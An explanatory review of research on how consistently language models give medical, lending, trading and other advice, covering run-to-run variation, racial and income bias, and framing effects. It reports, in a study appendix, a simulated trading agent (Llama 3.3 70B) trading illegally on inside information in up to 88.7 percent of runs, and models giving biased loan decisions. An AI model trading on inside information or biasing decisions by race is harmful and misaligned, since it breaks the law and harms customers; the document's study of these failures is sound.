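E[(Y_A − Y_B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B).

The first term is the effect of changing the photo, and the two variances are the noise from repeated queries on the same photo. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's estimates average 60 grams for a photo from above and 75 for one from the side, with a standard deviation of 6 grams for each photo. If we take one estimate from each photo, they will typically differ by √(225 + 36 + 36), or about 17 grams. Averaging nine queries per photo would cut each variance from 36 to 4, but the typical difference would still be about 15 grams, because averaging doesn't remove the error that comes from the angle.

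In the real data, GPT-5.1's estimates varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o. The two models varied by similar amounts on an identical photo, but GPT-5.1's estimates shifted more when the photo changed. Moving the camera affected them about as much as rearranging the dishes, while GPT-4o was less sensitive to the camera. Both models' estimates were steadiest for energy and varied more from run to run for salt and fibre, probably because a photo contains few clues to either.

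Wang and colleagues suggest taking several photos as well as asking several times, though they recognise that this takes users time and effort. They did not measure the true contents of the meals, so the study can't show which model was more accurate. Some sensitivity to the angle may be useful, because a side view can show that a bowl is deep. The second photo then contains new information, so a changed estimate isn't necessarily an inconsistency.

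### When only the patient's label changes

A patient's race or income is usually irrelevant to whether he needs a scan. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, tested whether labelling patients by such traits affects a model's advice. They used 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, and wrote each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no label, and each of the others described the patient as a member of a particular group. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

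The labels changed the recommendations. Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as doctors considered it necessary. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, while often recommending basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income.

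This is a failure of counterfactual consistency, which asking the same question again would not expose. The study covers so many cases that random differences between runs tend to cancel out, leaving any steady bias visible. For some labels, it is harder to decide when they should be irrelevant. Homelessness can be a good reason to keep a patient in hospital overnight, since he has nowhere to recover, but it is not a reason for an invasive procedure. Some of the differences are towards too much care, and an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric referral harms a patient too.

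### How much do doctors differ?

A model that changes its answer on a close case might still be more consistent than the doctors it advises. Landon and colleagues did not test doctors on their four cases, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' three-to-three split on apixaban.

The expert panel behind the questions that Gandini and colleagues used took part in a Delphi study, in which experts vote on statements to find out where they agree. Only 50 percent agreed on a statement about whether athletes recovering from a bone injury may run while in pain, and 78 percent agreed on how to manage a certain fracture of the foot in elite athletes. If everyone else on the panel disagreed, two experts picked at random would differ about half the time on the first and about a third of the time on the second. On the apixaban question, two models picked at random from the six would give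 different majority advice 60 percent of the time. The questions are too different for a proper comparison, but disagreement among specialists is clearly not rare.

Doctors also disagree when they judge advice. Gandini and colleagues had five specialists rate the systems' answers. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the specialists' agreement was 0.84 on accuracy but only 0.29 on whether an answer could cause harm. In the gynaecological study, two oncologists rated treatment plans without knowing their source. They gave full marks in 71 percent of their ratings of the plans that the tumour board's specialists had agreed on, compared with 57 percent for ChatGPT-5's plans.

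None of these studies gave the same doctor the same case twice, so they don't show whether doctors contradict themselves. The carbohydrate study also has no human comparison. When a reader objected, the author replied, without citing figures, that people are known to be inaccurate at counting carbohydrates but generally give a narrower spread of estimates. A fair test would give doctors or patients the same case again once they had time to forget their first answer, but it would still leave out a safeguard that hospitals already have. A doctor who told Mrs. Lind to wait yesterday can usually find that advice in her notes today, and must either follow it or explain the change. A model in a new session has the earlier advice only if somebody pastes it in.

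## Does the same financial case get the same answer twice?

A model labeling a sentence from a company report nearly always gives the same label on every run, but a model choosing a trade often picks something different the next time. Researchers have paid less attention to whether a model repeats its decision on an identical loan application. The best evidence on lending comes from an audit that changed applicants' race and found a bias that rerunning the same application would not reveal.

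### Labels, summaries and forecasts

In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) ran three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) 50 times over 50 days on five kinds of finance and accounting task, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. The models classified text, judged whether its tone was positive or negative, summarised it, answered questions about it and predicted companies' earnings. The material included annual reports, news articles, earnings calls and statements from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee.

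When asked whether a sentence was about the future, one of the simplest tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer on all 50 runs for more than 92 percent of sentences. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels, was above 0.93 for this task and above 0.94 for tone. It was 0.86 to 0.91 when the models sorted the Federal Reserve's statements into several categories. The less advanced models' predictions of future earnings varied substantially. Summaries kept much the same meaning from run to run, but their length typically varied by 8 to 15 percent.

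These results look far better than those for hospital cases, probably because few of the sentences were borderline. "We expect sales to grow next year", for example, is plainly about the future. But a loan officer is more likely to consult a model about an applicant near the bank's cut-off.

Newer models weren't always steadier. GPT-4o gave the most consistent earnings predictions, but the old GPT-3.5-turbo beat GPT-4o-mini on the Federal Reserve's statements.

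Wang and Wang also tested whether it helps to combine several runs by taking the majority label or the average number. Most of the benefit came within the first three to five runs. Their measure of how strongly runs agreed on a label rose from about 86 to 94 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 82 to 91 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Variation in text length fell from about 8.5 percent to 3 percent with five runs.

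Taking a majority vote over several runs helps a bank least with the applications on which the agent's answers vary most. Suppose an agent approves a loan application in 80 percent of runs. A majority vote of five runs approves it 94 percent of the time. If the agent approves it in 55 percent of runs, the vote raises that only to 59 percent. Voting also makes the agent's more common answer even more common, whether or not it is right.

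Rerunning a model also makes it possible to cheat. Wang and Wang use the term "G-hacking" for researchers who run a generative model many times and report only the results they like. They consider the risk low for most finance research, and in their simulations 97 percent of the statistical conclusions drawn from the models' varying outputs were correct. The risk is greater with close decisions. If an agent approves an application in 40 percent of runs, a loan officer who wants to approve it has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one approval in five runs. A bank can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and recording all of them.

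### Word-for-word agreement

A bank may have to reproduce a report for an auditor months after writing it. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) therefore used a much stricter test, in which two outputs matched only if every character was the same. It ran five models on three tasks at two temperatures, 16 times for each combination, or 480 runs in all.

For the first task, the models answered questions about the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages that a search tool had retrieved. For the second, they turned plain-English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For the third, they wrote a short client message that included a fixed legal disclaimer. The table gives the percentage of identical outputs, first at a temperature of 0 and then at 0.2.

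| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100, 56 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100, 88 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75, 56 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56, 25 | 100, 100 | 88, 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5, 12.5 | 12.5, 31 | 12.5, 12.5 |

The two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were fully repeatable at temperature zero. But with only 16 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 81 percent, so a bank that generates thousands of reports could still see mismatches.

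Most models repeated database queries more consistently than answers about filings, probably because there are fewer ways to write a correct query. Requiring an exact match suits an auditor who needs the original document, but it is too strict for a customer, who loses nothing if only the wording changes. Khatchadourian and Franco use credit assessment to illustrate why banks need repeatable outputs, but they did not test a loan decision.

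### Are larger models less repeatable?

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that repeatability falls as models get larger, and they advise banks to use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Five models are too few to support this conclusion, especially since they come from five developers and differ in much more than size. On database queries, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was as repeatable as the small ones, so the decline on that task comes entirely from GPT-OSS-120B.

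The software and hardware that ran the models may explain some of the differences. Qwen ran locally on the program Ollama, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service, watsonx.ai. Granite scored 100 percent on watsonx.ai, so the cloud service alone can't explain the differences. But a provider may spread a large model over more chips than a small one and batch its requests differently, and batching can change outputs even at temperature zero.

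The Thinking Machines Lab experiment on batching, which Khatchadourian and Franco cite, counts against their conclusion. It used Qwen3-235B, which is almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, yet the outputs all matched once the company changed the code. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from being repeatable. A fairer test would be to run GPT-OSS-120B on similar code and see whether its score rises.

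GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model. If it reasoned at length before each answer, its runs had more chances to diverge. Khatchadourian and Franco write that it scored 12.5 percent "regardless of configuration", but they report 31 percent on database queries at the higher temperature. Those scores correspond to 2 and 5 matching outputs out of 16, so the difference could easily be chance.

Other studies conflict on whether larger models are more consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM found that larger models gave much more repeatable answers to exam questions, while Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller agents were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These studies used different tasks and defined a match differently. A bank would learn more from testing the exact model it plans to use, on the service that will run it, than from considering the model's size. Khatchadourian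 and Franco also work for IBM, which makes one of the two models they rate highest.

### The same mortgage, a different race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested whether an applicant's race changes a model's advice on a mortgage. They took 1,000 real US loan applications from 2022 and wrote each in six versions that differed only in the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, at a temperature of zero, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

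They have revised the paper since its first release in May 2024. In the version of 1 August 2025, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with the same file. To put this in context, Bowen and colleagues compare it with the effect of credit scores. A rise of 61 points in the score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap was equivalent to

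(8.5 / 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120 points.

The same version also gives a figure of 52 points, which is the average across several models. Anyone quoting the study should say which figure they mean. The credit-score equivalent of a racial gap also depends on how strongly a model's decisions respond to credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants, but this was equivalent to only about 30 points because its rates responded much more to the score than its approvals did.

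The gap was wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of about 654, Black applicants' chance of approval was 13.3 percentage points lower. Bowen and colleagues estimate that a Black borrower with that score and an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years. In slides for a January 2026 conference, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report the same 8.5-percentage-point approval gap and the same 120-point credit-score equivalent, but estimate the extra interest at about $34,500.

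All eight models in a wider test recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. The racial gap in approvals varied more between models. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, which left little room for a gap. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74 percent of Black applicants, and when it did answer, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants.

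A bias like this can be perfectly repeatable. An agent that always approves a file when the applicant is white and always refuses the same file when the applicant is Black would pass any test of repeatability. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help, since Bowen and colleagues had already set it to zero.

Each version of an application got only one answer, but the comparison is still convincing because random variation between runs is unlikely to produce a gap of 8.5 points over 3,000 pairs.

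Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tried less direct cues. When they replaced the race with a name that most people associate with Black or white Americans, the approval gap was 1.3 points and the rate gap was 0.10 points. When they gave only the applicant's city, rates were 0.06 points higher for the city with the largest share of Black residents in each state than for the city with the smallest. The difference in approvals was not statistically significant.

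Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the rate gap by about 60 percent. Telling it to comply with fair lending laws cut the approval gap by about 70 percent and the rate gap by about 30 percent. These models were current in April 2024, so the results are weak evidence about how large the gaps are in today's models or how much such instructions would reduce them.

### How consistent are human underwriters?

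In one test, GPT-4 Turbo showed more racial bias than human lenders when it was told the borrower's race. Bowen and colleagues examined 1,000 real loans with known credit scores and later payment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, and the lenders' interest rates showed no significant racial gap after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size. GPT-4 Turbo's recommended rates also showed no significant gap when the prompt left out race, but when the prompt included it, the model recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit.

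People can make very different decisions about the same case. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a "noise audit" at an insurance company, in which underwriters priced the same cases independently. The audit measured the difference between each pair of underwriters' premiums as a percentage of their average, so premiums of $10,000 and $15,000 would differ by 40 percent. The underwriters disagreed far more than the company's executives had expected.

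The audit compared different people, whereas running one model twice is more like having one underwriter price the same case on two different days. The closest match to the audit would be to have several models price the same cases. A customer may not care about the difference, since her premium depends on luck whether it varies with the underwriter or with the run. But an insurer that replaced all its underwriters with one model would remove the disagreement between them and apply any error in that model's pricing to every customer.

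Wang and Wang's comparison with people has the same limitation. They took sentences that several finance experts had labelled as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the experts' agreement with one another to the agreement between a model's repeated runs. The models were more consistent than the experts on over half of the sentences and less consistent on fewer than 9 percent. Even where the experts disagreed significantly, the models' labels matched across runs 96.8 to 98.3 percent of the time. Wang and Wang see this as an advantage, but it also means that rerunning a model on an ambiguous sentence would not show an investor that experts disagreed about it.

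An AI agent that answers identical questions consistently may still be less consistent in everyday use. NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of a 2025 study by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, reports that models varied much less than people when given the same scenario repeatedly, but that small changes to the scenario often affected the models more. Two loan applicants rarely have identical files, so a bank should also check that small differences don't change its agent's decision too easily.

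### Agents that trade

Each decision a trading agent makes affects what it holds when it makes the next. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 450 pairs of runs in a simulated market, where both runs in a pair started from the same prompt. The first responses matched in 44.9 percent of pairs, and the decisions over all 24 trading periods matched in 19.8 percent.

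Neither figure measures exactly how often decisions repeat. The first is based on raw text, so two responses that recommend the same trade in different words may count as a mismatch. The second includes some justified differences, because one run in each pair filled orders immediately and the other delayed them, so the two agents could soon hold different portfolios. Even so, the second figure shows how quickly small inconsistencies add up. An agent that repeats each decision 93.5 percent of the time repeats all 24 only 20 percent of the time.

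Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, tested models on situations recorded on their own trading platform, where most agents trade cryptocurrency contracts and other derivatives at live prices but with pretend money. They gave the models each of 280 situations three times and removed the option of doing nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed which contract it chose, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35 percent of situations. Two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90 to 95 percent.

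Removing the option to do nothing probably raised these figures. An agent that would otherwise have stayed out of the market had to pick from a long list of contracts, perhaps with little reason to prefer any of them. The comparison between models may also be uneven. Barton and colleagues report a temperature of 0.6, but Anthropic accepts only 1.0 on its newer models, so Claude may have run at a higher temperature than the others, which would make its lead in consistency more impressive.

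Barton and colleagues found no measurable loss when the models reversed their decisions. This is probably because the models' picks were about as good as random ones, and swapping one random pick for another loses nothing on average. The result shouldn't reassure a bank, because some loans are better than others and reversing a decision can lose money.

Inconsistent trading can leave similar customers with very different results. On the same platform, identical prompt templates produced profits and losses that spanned about $3,500. In another case, two runs of the same trading set-up, about 15 minutes apart, ended in an $88 loss and a $21 gain. Some of these differences come from market movements rather than the models. The figures come from the platform's operators, and the model comparison has not been peer reviewed.

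Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaForgeBench* that trading agents produce different sequences of trades on identical market data, even at temperature zero. The agents also tend to buy just after selling, or sell just after buying. Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons. A model has no memory of its earlier trades unless the prompt includes them, and including them did not fully solve the problem. The model must also turn continuously changing prices into a choice to buy, hold or sell, so a small price movement can flip its decision.

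One proposal is for a model to write a trading rule as computer code, which a separate program then follows. The program makes the same trades whenever it is given the same prices, even if the rule is bad. Across six models, the average results barely changed when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, but this doesn't show that a model wrote the same rule each time.

Some trading studies report smaller differences between runs. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), the simplest agent returned 1.89 percent in January 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points over three runs. But two runs can earn similar returns from different trades, and three runs are too few to estimate the true spread well. If returns follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

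*Business Arena* (2026) has each model manage a business in a simulated marketplace ten times. Differences between runs of the same model account for 35.2 percent of the variation in final wealth. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one run, which four other models never did. The benchmark's reliability score, which is 1 when each model would get the same result every time it was tested, is 0.94 for an average of ten runs. The same formula gives about 0.63 for a single run, which is all a business owner gets. All the runs took place in the same simulated world, so they don't show how the models would do if market conditions changed.

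### A reliability profile for each agent

Banks and regulators have no standard way to describe how reliable a particular agent is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues dated September 2026, proposes one. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks.

A profile contains a testable claim that one agent, as a bank has set it up, works reliably within four limits: how much it does without a person, the environment it works in, the actions it may take and the controls around it. For example, a loan agent might collect an applicant's credit history and fill in the application, but wait for a person's approval before changing any bank record. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the profile must classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings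 suggest.

The evidence behind a profile can be at one of three levels. At the first, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. A profile's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any of the four limits. A new model or a new type of action can void the profile, which would help when providers replace models.

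Hsu and colleagues want testers to run each task repeatedly and to report most of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues use, without merging them into one score. They also want the bank to set minimum results before testing begins. But they don't say how many runs are enough, only that testers may need more when results vary or mistakes would be serious. The draft is a proposal and includes no test results for any agent.

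The draft profile by Hsu and colleagues defines reliability mainly as staying within limits, and an inconsistent agent can do that. A loan agent that approves the same application in six runs out of ten may never take a forbidden action. Whether it passes depends on the minimum consistency the bank has chosen. Hsu and colleagues also leave some questions of fairness out of the profile, so an agent with the racial gap that Bowen and colleagues found might still earn the highest level. Testers could catch the gap by treating two applications that differ only in race as equivalent inputs, but Hsu and colleagues do not tell them to.

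## Does the decision change when the same facts are worded differently?

Decisions often change with the wording. In one recent test of high-stakes advice, seven models changed their recommendation in about a third of cases when a question gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Most of these changes were between a definite answer and "uncertain", and the models rarely went from yes to no. People are prone to the same error, which psychologists were studying decades before language models existed.

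### Lives saved and lives lost

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another group read that 400 people would die under A, while B had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but 78 percent of the second group chose B.

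*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, reproduces the effect with the same problem. On a scale from 1 (strongly favour A) to 6 (strongly favour B), the average answer was 2.85 when the question mentioned lives saved and 3.84 when it mentioned deaths.

Wording also affects doctors' decisions. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked patients, physicians and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of being alive after five years, but some patients die during or soon after the operation. Eighteen percent of participants chose radiation when the figures showed how many patients survive, and 44 percent chose it when the figures showed how many die. The effect was about as large among physicians as among patients.

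Psychologists call each description a frame. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and give more weight to losses. So surgery seems worse to a doctor who reads that "ten in 100 die" than to one who reads that "90 in 100 survive", although both figures describe the same risk.

### FrameBench-HPS

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this error when they give advice. Their benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, has 240 scenarios, 60 in each of four areas: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, from which the researchers selected and edited the final 240. They wrote versions of each scenario with four different chances of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) and worded each version three ways, which makes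 2,880 prompts.

In one scenario, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of his $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, while the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that the investment will not lead to one. The third version is meant to be neutral, but it also states the chance of the good outcome, so the main comparison is between the other two. Each model, run at a temperature of zero, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

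The recommendation changed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4 percent). Only 42 comparisons (0.63 percent) had a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. In the other 2,111, the recommendation moved into or out of "uncertain".

| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes-no reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
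| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average considerably. The other six average about 27 percent.

At least 92 percent of the changes made the advice more cautious when the prompt mentioned failure. The answer changed from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version in 1,301 comparisons, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. Random variation would have made the advice less cautious about as often as more cautious.

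A change from "uncertain" to "no" can affect what happens next. An investor might ask to see the startup's accounts after hearing "uncertain" but drop the idea after hearing "no". If a bank's software acts on every "yes" and sends every "uncertain" to a member of staff, the wording determines which customers get a human review. A tester who counted only switches between "yes" and "no" would have concluded that framing had almost no effect on these models' answers.

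The models also rated the same action as riskier in the loss version, by 0.29 points on average. The difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent and 0.11 points when it was 80 percent. This may be because the loss version describes a 20 percent chance of success as an 80 percent chance of failure, which puts a large number next to the bad outcome. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which version each came from, and they also found that responses to the loss version presented the action as riskier.

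The prompts contain very few facts. The investor doesn't say how much he could make or lose, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer and neither "yes" nor "no" can be called wrong. A model given a full file might depend less on the wording of one sentence.

### Is it the wording or the noise?

Some of these changes would have happened without any change in wording, since models can vary between runs even at temperature zero. To measure how many, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three models three times. Two answers to the same version disagreed 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent when one answer was to the gain version and the other to the loss version. The difference due to wording is roughly 27 percentage points. The 7.1 percent would probably be higher at a temperature of 1, which some providers now require.

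These figures are averages over three models whose results differed widely. With the conversational prompts, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5 percent of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1 percent. On the full benchmark, though, Gemini changed its recommendation more often than Claude. The conversational test used different prompts and far fewer scenarios, so the reversal could have several causes, but a hospital shouldn't choose between two models based on framing scores from a single style of question.

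### Why stating both probabilities works

The researchers tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. The first, canonicalization, rewrites every input into one standard form before the model decides. They replaced the gain or loss sentence with one stating both a 60 percent probability that the action leads to a positive outcome and a 40 percent probability that it does not. This reduced the share of comparisons in which the recommendation changed from 34.2 percent to 6.7 percent. The second remedy instructed the model to work out both probabilities and disregard whether the prompt used positive or negative terms, which reduced the share only to 22.8 percent.

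Canonicalization works better than the instruction because it makes the two versions identical. The remaining 6.7 percent is therefore noise between runs, close to the 7.1 percent measured earlier. The instruction leaves the original sentence in the prompt, so a model can correctly work out that the odds are 60 to 40 and still lean towards caution, because every token it produces depends partly on the words "will not".

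Canonicalization hides the wording from the model but does not make the model less sensitive to it. It needs software that can find the probability in a message and rewrite it correctly. This was easy in the experiment because each scenario had a marked slot for the sentence stating the probability, but a patient who writes "most people I know did badly on this drug" gives the software no number to convert. The standard sentence is also a frame, since it always mentions success first. If putting failure first would make every recommendation more cautious, the agent would be consistent with either order, but its advice would depend on which one the developer chose.

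### Other ways of wording a medical question

Patients often ask whether a treatment works without mentioning any probability. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model then judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. The answers agreed 76.2 percent of the time when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0 percent of the time when they asked one positive and one negative question.

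Wording mattered much less here than in FrameBench-HPS, and noise mattered more. The models had the trial evidence, which may have made their answers less sensitive to wording. They also ran at their default temperatures and wrote free text that another model had to interpret, both of which add disagreement regardless of the question.

The gap was wider in four-message conversations, with agreement of 78.4 percent for repeated positive conversations and 70.7 percent for opposed ones. But in the negative conversations the user also says that a friend tried the treatment without success and that many online reviews are bad, which adds weak evidence as well as changing the wording. Some of the single questions have the same problem, since "my doctor says X won't work" is a different fact from "my doctor says X will work".

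Using plain language, such as "womb cancer" instead of "uterine carcinosarcoma", did not measurably change the size of the framing gap. Yun and colleagues also compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Answers to opposed questions were almost as similar as answers to identical ones, so a tester who relied on this similarity score would have missed the framing effect.

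A patient's tone can also change the decision. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered clinically meaningless details in patients' messages. According to Yun and colleagues, this shifted treatment recommendations by 7 to 9 percent on average. In a follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four older models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of patients' cases. Some versions added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", some added exclamations, and some changed or removed the patient's gender. The researchers conclude that these changes affected the models more than the students, while AI-written summaries affected the students more.

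The comparison with the students uses mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. It is low when answers change, but it is also low when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, and these models almost never recommended that a patient manage at home. A model that recommends home care for 2 percent of patients and never changes its answers would score only 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it for half the patients and changes one answer in ten would score 0.53 bits. Because the measure can score a perfectly consistent model far below a less consistent student, the study may exaggerate how much tone changes the models' recommendations.

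Some rewordings change how sure a speaker sounds. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on medical questions fell when the prompt included someone else's opinion stated assertively, and recommends hedged wording instead. A specialist's confident opinion can be a reason to reconsider an answer, but the mere omission of "I think" is not.

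### Are reasoning models less affected?

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose as if only the average payoff mattered, and they were consistent across gains and losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were much less consistent than the reasoning models, and also less consistent than the people. Among the related open models they compared, those trained in mathematical reasoning fell into the first group.

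This is weaker evidence about framing than it sounds, because the gain and loss versions describe different facts. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. To count as consistent, the model has to choose the gamble in the gain version and the certain loss in the loss version, because the gamble averages 4,000, which is better than 3,500 as a gain but worse as a loss. A person who dislikes risk might reasonably choose the certain amount both times, and she would get the lowest possible score on that pair without contradicting herself. The study also used only three pairs of gambles.

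Reasoning models showed less of an advantage on FrameBench-HPS, which does keep the facts the same. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their recommendations about as often as the seven models did on average. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out long reasoning before answering, changed its recommendations least often. Reasoning probably helps most when a question contains everything needed to calculate an answer. A question about a gamble does, but the question about the startup doesn't say how much the investor could gain.

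### Do agents keep to one policy?

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) tests whether an agent follows one policy when only the wording of its situation changes. In each of its three scenarios, an agent must either act or hold back. In the first, the agent detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. In the second, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial firm's agent has been told to send customers a link to the privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer about his data. Each test gives the agent a scripted history and records one decision. This is closer to real agent work than an exam question is, but the agent doesn't carry out a long task.

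The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times on nine models at a temperature of 0.7. They score stability as

S = 1 − √(average of B/0.30),

where B is the variance between the five wordings' rates of acting at one level of seriousness, after subtracting the part expected from chance, and 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have. At a single level, an agent that acts in 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent of runs under the five wordings scores 0.89. An agent that never acts under two of them and always acts under the other three scores about 0.

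Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap between two wordings at the same level, 99 percentage points, meaning it nearly always acted under one wording and almost never under the other. GPT-5.4's largest gap was 97 points, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap above 50. Chance can't explain gaps of that size. If an agent acted in half of all runs whatever the wording, the highest and lowest of five rates would typically differ by about 12 points. But these are each model's largest gaps across three scenarios and five levels, so they don't show how much wording usually affects an agent's decisions.

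Libert and colleagues require three other things of a coherent policy. An agent's behaviour should move in only one direction as the stakes rise, its choices should not be close to a coin toss, and it should take an option that everyone involved prefers and has permitted. No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the financial firm. In the financial scenario, most models disclosed the information in roughly half of their runs. A model's score in one scenario did not predict its score in another.

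The paper concludes that it may be impossible to align today's agents with human values. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion, and some of the results point the other way. The models that didn't already stop the chemical leak nearly every time all stopped it more often as it became more harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs when the extra cost was lowest and in 2 percent when it was highest. In these cases the agents responded to the harm and the cost as well as to the wording.

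An appendix covers a simulated trading agent that can trade illegally on inside information. The researchers changed details such as the company's name, the names of the agent's tools and the phrasing of messages. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0 to 88.7 percent across versions of the scenario. Rephrasing the messages had a far stronger effect than changing the name of the agent's manager or the traded stock. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did not trade illegally under any wording. They may have a firm policy against insider trading, or may have learned to recognise this scenario, which other researchers had published earlier.

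### Is some of this a fault in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have overstated how sensitive models are to wording by scoring answers too rigidly. If the correct answer is "car" and a reworded prompt leads the model to say "automobile", a program that looks for an exact match marks it wrong. Another common scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to each listed option, rather than using its written answer.

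Researchers put questions from six benchmarks to seven models in 12 wordings. Under the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across wordings. When another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

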